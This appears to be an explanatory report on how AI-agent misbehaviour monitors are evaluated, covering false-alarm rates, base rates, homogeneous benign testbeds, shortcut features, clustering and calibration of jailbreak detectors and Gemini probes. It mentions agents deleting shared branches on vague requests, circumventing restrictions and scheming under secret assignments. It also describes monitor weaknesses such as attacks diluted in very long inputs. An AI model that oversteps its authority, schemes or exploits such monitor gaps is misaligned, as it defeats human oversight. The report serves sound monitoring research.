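# Testing AI misbehaviour monitors against realistic harmless behaviour: synthetic testbeds, plasmode simulation and logged agent traces

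## Monitors, testbeds and the role of harmless examples

A misbehaviour monitor is a system that reads the record, or trace, of an AI agent's work and flags whatever looks harmful or unauthorised. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files or send messages, and chooses each next step based on the results. Some companies now let agents work without a person approving each action, and rely partly on a monitor, often a second language model, to watch them. Anyone using a monitor needs to know how often it catches misbehaviour and how often it flags ordinary work. Researchers measure both rates on a testbed, a set of traces labelled benign or misbehaving, with rules for scoring the monitor. They calculate the false-alarm rate from the harmless traces alone, which are called the benign class.

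### Traces and monitors

An agent trace is the record of one agent session: the user's messages, the agent's own text, its tool calls and their results. Usage varies slightly. OpenAI's *Trace grading* defines a trace as the end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls. The same model leaves different-looking traces in different scaffolds because the tool names and the layout of the results differ.

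In a short example coding session, a developer reports that a login form accepts an empty password and asks for a fix. The agent lists the files in the authentication folder, opens two of them, adds a check to one and runs the tests. A test fails because of a misspelt variable, so the agent corrects the spelling and runs the tests again. The developer finds the new error message too long, and the agent shortens it. The developer then mentions in passing that the agent could clean up old branches (parallel copies of the code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server and deletes those whose names match a pattern.

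That last step is based on an incident in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the monitor inside the company's coding agent. Anthropic counts the deletion as misbehaviour because it was irreversible, the request was vague, and the developer may have meant only the local branches. If the developer had specified the branches on the server, the same command would have been routine. A benign look-alike is harmless activity that resembles misbehaviour in this way, such as authorised security work or an emergency fix.

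Monitors differ in how much of the trace they read and when they run. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, define a monitor as a language model plus a prompt. Theirs reads the user's messages, the tool calls and the tool outputs of a finished session, and returns a suspicion score from 1 to 10. They first remove the agent's private reasoning because, they argue, it can be illegible or unfaithful to what the model is doing. The monitor in Claude Code reads only the user's messages and the tool calls, and returns a yes or no before a risky action runs. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it cannot sway the monitor's decision towards approval.

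Someone has to set a threshold to turn a monitor's scores into alarms. For example, every trace that scores 7 or more might go to a human reviewer.

### Scoring a monitor

Suppose a testbed holds 500 misbehaving and 500 benign traces, and a monitor with a threshold of 7 produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving traces | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Benign traces | 5 | 495 | 500 |

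The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of misbehaving traces the monitor flags (400 of 500, or 80%). The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign traces it flags (5 of 500, or 1%). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct (400 of 405, or about 99%). The operating point is the threshold together with the TPR and FPR it gives. Lowering the threshold to 5 would catch more misbehaviour but also raise more false alarms.

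Anthropic measured an FPR of 0.4% per action for its deployed monitor. If errors were independent, a session with 100 checked actions would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrongful block. Anthropic can tolerate this because a blocked agent usually finds another way to do the job. An agent can't make up for false positives this way when a monitor sends whole sessions to a human reviewer.

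Many papers also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. The curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a random misbehaving trace gets a higher suspicion score than a random benign one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review from medical statistics, also describes AUROC as the average TPR over all possible FPRs. This is a drawback for monitoring, since most of those FPRs are far too high to use. Storf and colleagues therefore score only the part of the curve below an FPR of 20%. Even that limit is generous, since an FPR of 20% on a million harmless traces means 200,000 false alarms.

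Only precision depends on how common misbehaviour is, and in a testbed the builder decides how common it is.

### Rare misbehaviour and the false-positive rate

Suppose the same monitor runs, at the same threshold, on a million traces from deployment, of which 100 contain misbehaviour. It flags 80 of the 100, along with 1% of the other 999,900, which is about 10,000 false alarms. A reviewer who opens an alarm therefore finds misbehaviour less than 1% of the time, although the monitor's precision on the testbed was 99%.

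If π is the share of traces that contain misbehaviour, then

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Raising the TPR in the example from 80% to 100% increases precision only from about 0.8% to 1%. Cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.01%, with the TPR still at 80%, leaves 100 false alarms and 80 correct ones, which raises precision to 44%.

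The same arithmetic applies to intrusion detection in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation that writes a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system, and expected that a security officer who got mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

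The same gap appears in tests of agent monitors. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but it raised about twelve false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions contained attacks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 0.97 or more on a test set in which 87% of the runs were failures. At a false positive rate of 10%, the expected precision falls to 0.06 when only 1% of runs fail. The paper recommends setting the threshold by the number of alerts that staff can handle.

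How rare misbehaviour is in practice depends heavily on what counts as misbehaviour. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a second-hand summary of an Anthropic safety document, the company found through monitoring that agents circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model outputs), which is about the order of magnitude in the example above. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a broader definition in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, and found 16,118 breakdowns that made a developer correct the agent or push back in 20,574 real sessions. Most of these wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. A monitor for serious misbehaviour has to let nearly all such sessions pass.

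A small set of harmless traces cannot show that a monitor's false positive rate is low enough. With 500 traces, the smallest nonzero rate a test can measure is 0.2%. If the monitor flags none of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 false alarms in a million harmless traces. This calculation assumes that the 500 traces are independent draws from the traffic the monitor will face. If they come from different traffic, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise for that traffic but does not correct the mismatch.

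### Why testbeds are synthetic

The simplest remedy would be to test monitors on real sessions, both harmful and harmless. The first obstacle is that real misbehaviour is hard to collect. Anthropic had 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees but could assemble only 52 real cases of its agent overstepping, because each case required the agent to attempt something dangerous in a live session and someone to capture and label it. Real examples of scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues its own goals, are even scarcer. Storf and colleagues induce scheming by giving the agent a secret harmful assignment, then delete that assignment from the trace the monitor reads.

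Privacy is another obstacle, because real traces contain emails, travel plans, proprietary code and credentials. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), who present *SynAE*, a framework for judging synthetic agent data, say developers replace production records with artificial ones partly for this reason. They add that real records are often too few for a thorough test, especially before a product launches.

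Labels are also expensive. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, call the lack of reliably annotated data the key challenge in measuring monitors. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, was already using monitors on its own tests when it built a manually reviewed set of traces to check whether the monitors worked. Using a language model to label data saves money but introduces errors. When Tang and colleagues had a model extract breakdowns from their sessions, a second automated check rejected nearly half of what it had found.

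Synthetic traces avoid much of this. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on judging the safety of long agent sessions, lists their advantages as scale, control over the type and difficulty of the risk, and an even balance of safe and risky cases. It also warns that they can contain patterns specific to the model that generated them.

These reasons are much stronger for misbehaviour than for harmless behaviour. Ordinary sessions are plentiful, so rarity doesn't justify inventing them. Privacy is still a problem, as is labelling, because someone has to confirm that supposedly harmless logs are harmless. There is also a reasonable argument for producing both classes the same way, because if the misbehaving traces came from a simulator and the benign ones from live logs, a monitor could tell them apart by style alone.

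### Where harmless traces come from

The cheapest way to produce benign traces is to have a language model write them. The model either writes a whole session, including the tool results, or plays the agent while a second model simulates the computer. Storf and colleagues use both methods to produce material for tuning their monitors. Neither method runs any commands. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026), a paper on training data for coding models, notes that this keeps costs low but that the model may make up the results. *ATBench* (2026) reports that human judges rated the benchmark's simulated traces 4.09 out of 5 for realism, but cautions against treating their distribution as that of deployed agents.

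Other testbeds run a working agent on set tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computer where mistakes do no harm, so the commands and error messages are real. The final test set of Storf and colleagues is of this type, and its benign traces are the runs in which the agent received no secret assignment. The confirmed benign runs that METR keeps as controls also come from set tasks. These tasks are not work that anyone needed done, and their variety is limited because sandboxes take engineering effort to build and money to run.

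Curated prompts are a third source. Yang and colleagues draw on existing collections of questions, coding problems and answers, and pair each misbehaving response with a harmless response to the same request, such as a secure version of an insecure program. Because the request is the same, a monitor cannot succeed by recognising the topic. But many of the items are single answers, which are far shorter and tidier than a working session.

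The remaining option is to use logs of real use. Examples include the 10,000 tool calls that Anthropic used to measure its FPR and the sessions that Tang and colleagues gathered from 1,639 public code repositories, some of them from developers who had opted in to sharing. The requests, mistakes and users in these logs are real, but researchers still have to establish that the logged behaviour is harmless.

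A benign class is homogeneous when its traces are much more alike than the harmless work of deployed agents. In the extreme case, one model, with its habits of phrasing and planning, produced all the traces in one scaffold, on a handful of tasks, for one style of user, with few errors and detours. Uniformity among users is easy to overlook. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers in a customer-service benchmark with 451 people and found that the simulated customers had been too cooperative, too uniform in style and too ready to give all their information at the start. Tang and colleagues describe how real developers refine their requests turn by turn and change direction when they see the results. In the data from Tang and colleagues, the median session had one user message with the coding agent Codex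 and eight with another, OpenCode.

Real data can be as uniform as simulated data, for example when a log comes from one team that uses one agent for one kind of job. Synthetic data can also be varied, as in the sandbox runs of Storf and colleagues, which mix three models and five environments. Wang and colleagues therefore measure a dataset's diversity separately from its fidelity, meaning its resemblance to real data. If a benign class falls short on either, the measured FPR may be lower than the one reviewers will see in deployment.

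How much of a monitor's measured performance is due to the harmless traces in its testbed being alike? If the harmless traces came from the logs of real agents, with known misbehaviour inserted into some of them, would the measured performance match performance in deployment?

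## How a uniform benign class raises measured performance

Harmless traces that are too similar can raise a monitor's measured performance for three reasons. Their suspicion scores may vary less than those of real work, the traces may leave out the kinds of work that cause most false alarms, and they may share an accidental feature that the misbehaving traces lack. Uniformity also makes a result look more certain than it is, because near-copies are counted as independent evidence.

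### Scores that vary too little

In a hypothetical example, a monitor scores traces on a continuous scale. Its scores for misbehaving traces follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The benign traces in the testbed are all small bug fixes, and their scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation.

To get an FPR of 1%, the testbed's builder sets the threshold at 2.33, the score that only 1% of the benign traces exceed. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) defines thresholds in the same way for detectors of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. With the threshold at 2.33, the imaginary monitor catches 75% of the misbehaving traces. Its AUROC is 0.983.

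Real harmless work includes many types of task, and some look more suspicious than others. A database migration might get higher scores than a bug fix because it involves credentials and deletions. Suppose each type of task shifts the scores of its traces, and these shifts have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The variance between tasks adds to the variance within them, so the total is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.41. The mean harmless score is still 0, but the threshold of 2.33 is now only 1.65 standard deviations above it, so 5% of harmless traces exceed the threshold.

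Reviewers would therefore get five times as many false alarms as the testbed predicted. Raising the threshold to 3.29 brings the FPR back to 1% but lowers the TPR from 75% to about 39%. The AUROC falls only from 0.983 to 0.958 because it averages the TPR over all FPRs, and the TPR drops mainly at low ones.

This version assumes that the type of task affects only harmless traces. Misbehaviour also happens during bug fixes and migrations, so its scores probably shift too. If they vary by task as much as harmless scores do, the TPR at a threshold of 3.29 is about 42% and the AUROC is 0.933. The TPR is slightly higher than before because the threshold is above the average misbehaviour score, so a wider spread puts more of those scores over it.

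The gap between testbed and deployment grows as the target FPR gets stricter. With misbehaving scores that don't vary by task, the results are:

| Target FPR | TPR on the testbed | Actual FPR on varied work | TPR after resetting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 46% | 1.4% | 8.5% |
| 0.01% | 24% | 0.43% | 1.2% |

At a target false-alarm rate of 0.01%, which is closer to what rare misbehaviour requires, the monitor raises 43 times as many false alarms as intended. The exact multiples depend on the scores following a bell curve, and real scores may have fatter or thinner tails. More generally, a strict threshold depends on the most suspicious-looking harmless traces, and a uniform benign class contains too few of them.

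A uniform testbed can also rank two monitors in the wrong order. Suppose a second monitor's scores don't depend on the type of task, but it gives misbehaving traces an average score of 2.6, compared with the first monitor's 3. On the bug-fix testbed, the second monitor catches 61% of misbehaving traces at an FPR of 1%, and the first catches 75%. On varied work, the second still catches 61%, but the first catches only about 40%.

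Real detectors can also have a high AUROC but perform poorly at a particular threshold. One detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested on the language model Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family of jailbreaks, but caught only 0.2% of them at the threshold for a 5% FPR.

### Missing kinds of work

Harmless work can also be divided into a few named groups. If group k makes up a share w_k of harmless traces, and the monitor flags a fraction FPR_k of that group, then

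overall FPR = Σ w_k × FPR_k.

*Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez, 2018) gives the same relation for medical tests. At any single threshold, a test's overall FPR is the average of its FPRs in the groups of healthy people, weighted by group size.

Suppose two companies run the same monitor at the same threshold. The figures are again invented:

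| Kind of harmless work | FPR | Share at company A | Share at company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | 0.2% | 90% | 70% |
| Infrastructure work | 2% | 8% | 20% |
| Authorised security work | 15% | 2% | 10% |
| **Overall FPR** | | **0.64%** | **2.04%** |

A testbed of routine edits alone would give an FPR of 0.2%, or 2,000 false alarms per million harmless traces. Company A would get 6,400 and company B 20,400. Security work is only 2% of the harmless traces at company A, but it causes nearly half of the false alarms (0.30 of the 0.64 percentage points). The omission is easy to miss because a testbed could cover 98% of company A's harmless work and still leave out the largest source of false alarms there.

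Sampling at random from company A's traces would remove the bias, but the estimate would still be noisy. A sample of 500 would contain about ten security traces, and there is a 20% chance that the monitor would flag none of them. If the builder tests enough traces from each group, the formula can be used to estimate the overall FPR for any company whose group shares are known, provided each group's FPR is similar there. It can't be used to estimate the FPR of a group missing from the testbed.

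Leaving out a group of harmless traces distorts the measured FPR more when that group's FPR differs more from the rest. In *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of agents hijacked through instructions planted in their inputs, a crude classifier flagged 10.5% of ordinary benign traces, 11.6% of "hard negatives" and 18.7% of traces in which an attack had failed. Its FPR over all three kinds of harmless trace was 12.5%. Testing on the ordinary traces alone would have understated that figure by only two percentage points.

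The bug-fix example applies the same formula to very many groups. At the original threshold, a type of task with a shift of 0 has an FPR of 1%, and a type with a shift of 2 has an FPR of 37%. About 16% of types have a shift of 1 or more, and they cause nearly three quarters of the false alarms. The average FPR over all types is 5%, but half of the types have an FPR of 1% or less, so a builder who picks one type at random has an even chance of measuring an FPR that low.

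### Giveaway features

A giveaway feature is an accidental difference between a testbed's classes that lets a classifier tell them apart without assessing behaviour. Suppose one script generated all the harmless traces in a folder called "demo", and another script generated the misbehaving traces elsewhere. A classifier trained on part of this testbed could score well on the rest by learning the folder name, while learning very little about misbehaviour.

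The bug-fix numbers can illustrate how much this might matter. Misbehaving traces again average a score of 3 and the testbed's benign traces average 0, but now half of that gap comes from the folder name. Real harmless traces don't have the name, so they average 1.5. At the threshold of 2.33, their FPR is about 20% instead of the testbed's 1%. Raising the threshold to restore an FPR of 1% cuts the TPR from 75% to 20%. The AUROC is 0.86 with real harmless traces, down from 0.983 on the testbed.

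Missing variety and giveaway features are easy to confuse, because both can come from a background factor such as the type of task. *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) separates the two with a simulated medical test that is equally accurate at two centres but gives higher scores at one. If half the patients at each centre are ill, combining the centres under one threshold makes the test look worse than it is at either. This is because the scores vary for a reason unrelated to illness, as they do when harmless work includes many types of task. If instead 83% of the patients at the high-scoring centre are ill and 36% at the other, the combined data make the test look better than it is at either, because the centre is a giveaway feature that helps to predict who is ill.

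A feature that predicts the labels may have no effect on a given monitor. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, therefore check whether a simple rule based on a suspect feature can predict the labels, whether the monitor's decisions correlate with the feature, and whether the monitor changes its decision when someone edits the feature but leaves the agent's action unchanged. Only the third check tests whether the monitor responds to the feature.

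They applied the questions to a tag labelled "INFORMATION", which one benchmark puts around text planted by an attacker. The tag appeared in the history of all 352 unsafe steps, but also in 321 of the 868 safe ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a monitor with only a prompt, blocked 74% of the safe steps with the tag and 0.4% of those without it. The two groups of safe steps also differed in their requests and risks, so the tag may not explain the whole gap. To test its effect, the researchers took 64 steps with the tag, half of them safe, and reworded the tag to say that the content was untrusted and external. Haiku's rate of blocking the safe steps fell by about 17 percentage points, while it still blocked every unsafe one. Changing only the layout of the input lowered the rate by about 3 points.

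The same rewording had no average effect on GPT-5.6 Luna, although Luna had also blocked safe steps with the tag more often than those without it. Some of the change in Haiku's results may be a sensible response to better information, because the new wording makes it clearer where the text came from. Still, the Haiku result shows that a benchmark's wording can alter a monitor's measured FPR even when the monitor was not trained on that benchmark.

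Finding a giveaway also doesn't show that it explains a high score. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a paper on classifiers of malicious prompts, removed every shortcut it had identified, and the average AUROC fell only from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features made up for the missing ones. They could be real signs of malice or unnoticed giveaways, and it's impossible to tell which from the AUROC alone.

A simple check on a benchmark is to run a deliberately crude classifier on it. *AgentDrift* gave its classifier only six summary numbers for each trace, with no information about the trace's meaning or the order of events. The classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.734, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. It flagged 88% of full hijacks but only 8% of partial ones, a lower rate than for ordinary benign traces. A monitor's success on full hijacks in this benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of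 judgement than its success on partial ones.

Another approach is to build the two classes in pairs. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) describes a benchmark of 108 pairs, each with a benign trace and one in which the agent drifts from its task. Both traces in a pair have the same task, starting environment and early steps, and each class has 531 steps in total. Pairing removes many possible giveaways, but it does not make the traces more varied. One model wrote all 216 traces, which average about five steps each, so a monitor could do well on every pair and still raise many false alarms on long, messy sessions.

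### Near-copies and false certainty

Uniformity also affects how much confidence a result deserves. If a monitor's true FPR is p, the chance that it flags none of n independent harmless traces is (1 − p)^n. When there are no alarms, the upper 95% confidence limit on the FPR is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. A builder who wants to show that a monitor's FPR is below 0.01% needs about 30,000 independent harmless traces with no alarms.

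Smaller tests can easily show no failures by chance. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if the true rate of harmful model outputs is 1 in 1,000, a test with 520 independent prompts will find none 59% of the time. The same calculation applies to false alarms on 520 independent harmless traces.

These calculations fail when the traces are not independent. Fifty runs of one task share its files, its instructions and whatever makes it look suspicious, so if the monitor flags one run it will probably flag others. The usual correction is the design effect,

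1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of traces in a cluster, such as the runs of one task, and ρ measures how alike they are. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* defines ρ as the variance between clusters divided by the total variance. When ρ is 0, each trace counts in full. When ρ is 1, the traces in a cluster all give the same result, and the whole cluster counts as one trace. Dividing the number of traces by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information.

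In the bug-fix example, half of the variance in harmless scores is between types of task, so ρ is 0.5 for the scores. It is lower for the alarms, about 0.2 at the original threshold, because many differences in score don't move a trace across the threshold. If a testbed has 500 harmless traces, 50 from each of ten types of task, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8, and the effective sample size is about 46. If the true FPR is 5%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.0 if the traces are treated as independent. Zero alarms would suggest an upper limit on the FPR of roughly 6.5%, compared with 0.6% under the same assumption of independence.

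That 6.5% is only a rough guide. Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into an exact confidence interval, because the design effect is an approximation that corrects a variance, and recommends a model that includes the clustering directly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of calculating intervals for clustered test questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

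The size of the correction varies widely between real tests. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for clustering in language model tests tripled the standard error for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10% for RACE-H, another reading test. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions generated from each rule, is an extreme case. The correlation within a rule was about 0.9 and the design effect about 40, so the benchmark carried as much information as about 130 independent questions.

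Repetition doesn't by itself raise or lower the measured rate, but counting repeated cases as independent makes the standard error too small, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out for repeated outputs from one prompt. Real logs also have clusters, since one developer may produce hundreds of similar sessions.

A clustering correction also needs several clusters. If all 500 traces come from one type of task, they contain no information about how the FPR differs between types, so ρ can't be estimated.

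### When uniformity does not help the monitor

A uniform benign class can also make a monitor look worse than it is. If the benign class consisted only of hard look-alikes, such as the authorised security work at company A, the measured FPR would be 15%, although the company's overall rate is 0.64%. A builder who then raised the threshold until only 1% of the security traces exceeded it would miss misbehaviour that the monitor could have caught at an acceptable FPR. Such a benign class is useful for finding weaknesses but gives a poor estimate of the number of false alarms.

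The bias can be large. In one example from Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez, a medical test has an AUROC of about 0.72 among patients with the same value of a background factor, such as age. Higher values of the factor raise everyone's score. If the ill patients tend to have higher values, the distributions in the example imply that the same test has an overall AUROC of about 0.91. If the healthy patients tend to have them instead, the overall AUROC is about 0.38, which is worse than random scoring.

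Some uniformity doesn't affect measured performance. If every harmless trace in a testbed uses the same programming language, and the monitor would give the same scores to traces in other languages, adding those languages wouldn't change its FPR. Only variety that changes a monitor's scores matters, so measuring how varied the text is isn't enough to tell whether a benign class is varied enough for that monitor.

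A monitor with fixed rules can't learn a giveaway from a testbed. A rule that flags any command deleting a branch on a shared server, for example, would have the same FPR on a given set of traces whether or not the harmless ones all came from a "demo" folder. But a rule can match a giveaway by accident, and a person who adjusts the rules after seeing the testbed's results can build one in. The same applies to prompted language models, whose prompts people often tune on synthetic traces. Fixed rules also don't help when a testbed leaves out some kinds of harmless work. The branch rule will have few false positives on a testbed where nobody has a good reason to delete a branch, even if it would have many in real use.

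The performance lost to varied work can sometimes be recovered. If the type of task shifts harmless and misbehaving scores by the same amount, setting a separate threshold for each type, 2.33 above its average harmless score, restores the FPR of 1% and the TPR of 75%. Janes and colleagues calculate a curve this way for medical tests, with a separate threshold for each group of patients. The monitor's operator would have to know each task's type and have enough harmless traces of every type to find its threshold, and these are hard to collect for rare types.

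Exceptions also occur in real data. Tehabsim and colleagues set detector thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on a curated set of harmless prompts, then applied them to prompts from real users. Most detectors exceeded 5%, but HiddenDetect, running on the model Mistral, flagged only 2.6% of the harmless prompts in one collection and 1.6% in another.

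## The same detector tested on different harmless data

The bug-fix monitor and its scores were invented, but researchers have made the same comparison with real detectors. They keep the detector and its threshold fixed, change the harmless inputs and count the false alarms again. The best-controlled results come from detectors of dangerous chatbot prompts. Results for monitors of AI agents are more relevant to this report, but they come from different teams that used different labels and sometimes different versions of the monitor.

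### Thresholds set on curated prompts

An operator sets the threshold from a calibration set of harmless cases. Tehabsim and colleagues write the threshold as

τ = Q_(1−α) { s(x) : x in C },

where C is the calibration set, s(x) is the detector's score for prompt x, α is the intended FPR, and Q_(1−α) is the score that a share 1 − α of the calibration prompts do not exceed. If C holds 200 prompts and α is 5%, about ten of the prompts score above the threshold. Calibration transfer is the extent to which the threshold keeps the FPR near α on harmless prompts from another source.

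The team calibrated five jailbreak detectors on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They ran each detector on four chat models, with twelve families of jailbreak as the attacks. Four of the detectors use signals from inside the chat model:

- MTK compares a prompt's internal representations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless.
- GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces (the parameter changes it would call for in training) with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
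- HiddenDetect looks for internal signals related to refusal.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal representations.

The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, uses only the text and flags passages that are hard to predict. The harmless prompts from elsewhere were 500 test prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of what real people typed into chatbots.

On Dolly prompts that had played no part in the calibration, MTK's FPR stayed close to the intended 5%. With the same thresholds, the detectors flagged these shares of the harmless ToxicChat prompts:

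| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's rates of 11.6% to 27.2% mean 58 to 136 false alarms in 500 prompts, while the target was at most 25. On WildChat, the Dolly thresholds produced false alarm rates above the target in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. The exception was again HiddenDetect on Mistral.

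A calibration set of 200 is small, so part of the excess could be due to chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone could plausibly push the FPR up to about 9%, and most of the measured rates are higher than that even after correcting for the number of comparisons. They also recalibrated MTK on sets of ToxicChat prompts as small as the Dolly set. This still gave a lower FPR than the Dolly threshold did, so the size of the calibration set does not explain the gap. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed little, so a few suspicious prompts in the real-user data do not explain it either.

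The reason is that Dolly prompts get lower scores than real users' prompts, so a threshold set on Dolly is too low. For MTK and the linear probe, the lower scores may partly be due to 300 of the 800 harmless reference prompts also coming from Dolly, although these are not the same prompts as in the calibration set. But windowed perplexity uses no reference prompts, and its FPR on ToxicChat was still two to three times the target.

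The remedy is to calibrate on real users' prompts. Calibrated this way, MTK had an FPR between 3.2% and 5.4% on other ToxicChat prompts. Thresholds also transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, although not perfectly. But the detectors caught fewer attacks with the new thresholds. On Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of each attack family with the Dolly threshold and 57.0% with the new one. On Llama-3, the average fell from 93.3% to 74.2%. The linear probe on Vicuna fell from 76.5% to 40.3%, and GradSafe on Mistral from 75.4% to 35.0%.

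A test of MTK on Llama-2 with only Dolly as the benign class would have shown it catching 96.5% of attacks at an FPR of about 5%. On ToxicChat, MTK could catch 96.5% of attacks only by flagging nearly a quarter of harmless prompts, and it caught 57.0% when it flagged about 5% of them. At a stricter target FPR of 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any model.

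Small calibration errors can also have large effects. For one attack family on Llama-2, MTK's TPR rose from 11% to 100% as its FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

The study is limited evidence about agent monitors. The four chat models are small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and date from 2023 and 2024. The inputs are single prompts, with no tool calls or long sessions. An automatic process labelled the WildChat prompts as benign, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. The experiment shows that a threshold can fail when the harmless data change, but not how much of the failure comes from Dolly prompts being alike. Dolly differs from real traffic in its average score, and may or may not also be less varied.

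### Short and long requests to Gemini

Google DeepMind found a similar problem with the length of harmless inputs while building a monitor for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that use the internal states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes need far less computation than a second language model because Gemini computes those internal states anyway.

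The researchers call harmless data unrelated to security "overtriggering" data, and a probe should almost never fire on them. Their overtriggering sets combine random coding and chat traffic from Google products, stripped of personal information, with prompts from capability tests and synthetic prompts written for other purposes. They deliberately made the training, validation and test sets differ. The training traffic came from one Google product, and the validation and test traffic came from another. The test set consisted entirely of coding requests, which the validation set excluded.

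The benign class includes a separate set of "hard negatives", which are harmless requests about security, such as to explain a well-known past breach or review code for vulnerabilities. Security experts wrote or selected the short ones, and the longer conversations are synthetic.

The team chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted error, with weights of 50 for the FPR on overtriggering data, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for the FPR on hard negatives. The weights reflect a judgement that attacks are rare and that an occasional false alarm on a security question is acceptable. However, the team applied this rule to validation data that contained only short prompts.

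For the long inputs, the researchers took real users' coding requests from the short test set and had Gemini name public code repositories on related subjects. They added code from these repositories before or after each request, bringing the average prompt length to more than 900,000 tokens (word fragments), close to the limit of what Gemini accepts. The requests themselves were unchanged. The table gives results for three of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team prompted to act as a monitor. The first three columns of figures are FPRs.

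| Monitor | Short coding requests | Long coding requests | Short security questions | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 99.1% |
| Probe that takes the highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 82.1% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 6.1% |

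The first two probes look almost identical on short coding requests. On long ones, the probe that takes the highest-scoring tokens flags most harmless prompts, and the averaging probe flags almost no prompts, whether harmless or attacks. The averaging probe misses attacks because a short attack inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code barely changes the average. The other probe raises false alarms because every extra token is another chance of a high score. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the rest, a 1,000-token prompt would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time.

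The probe that the team chose for further tests takes weighted averages within ten-token windows and uses the highest one. This kept its false positive rate on long inputs near 1%, although it was trained only on short ones. Training a different type of probe directly on long inputs gave a similar rate of 1.17%, but Kramár and colleagues report that this made training 22 times as expensive.

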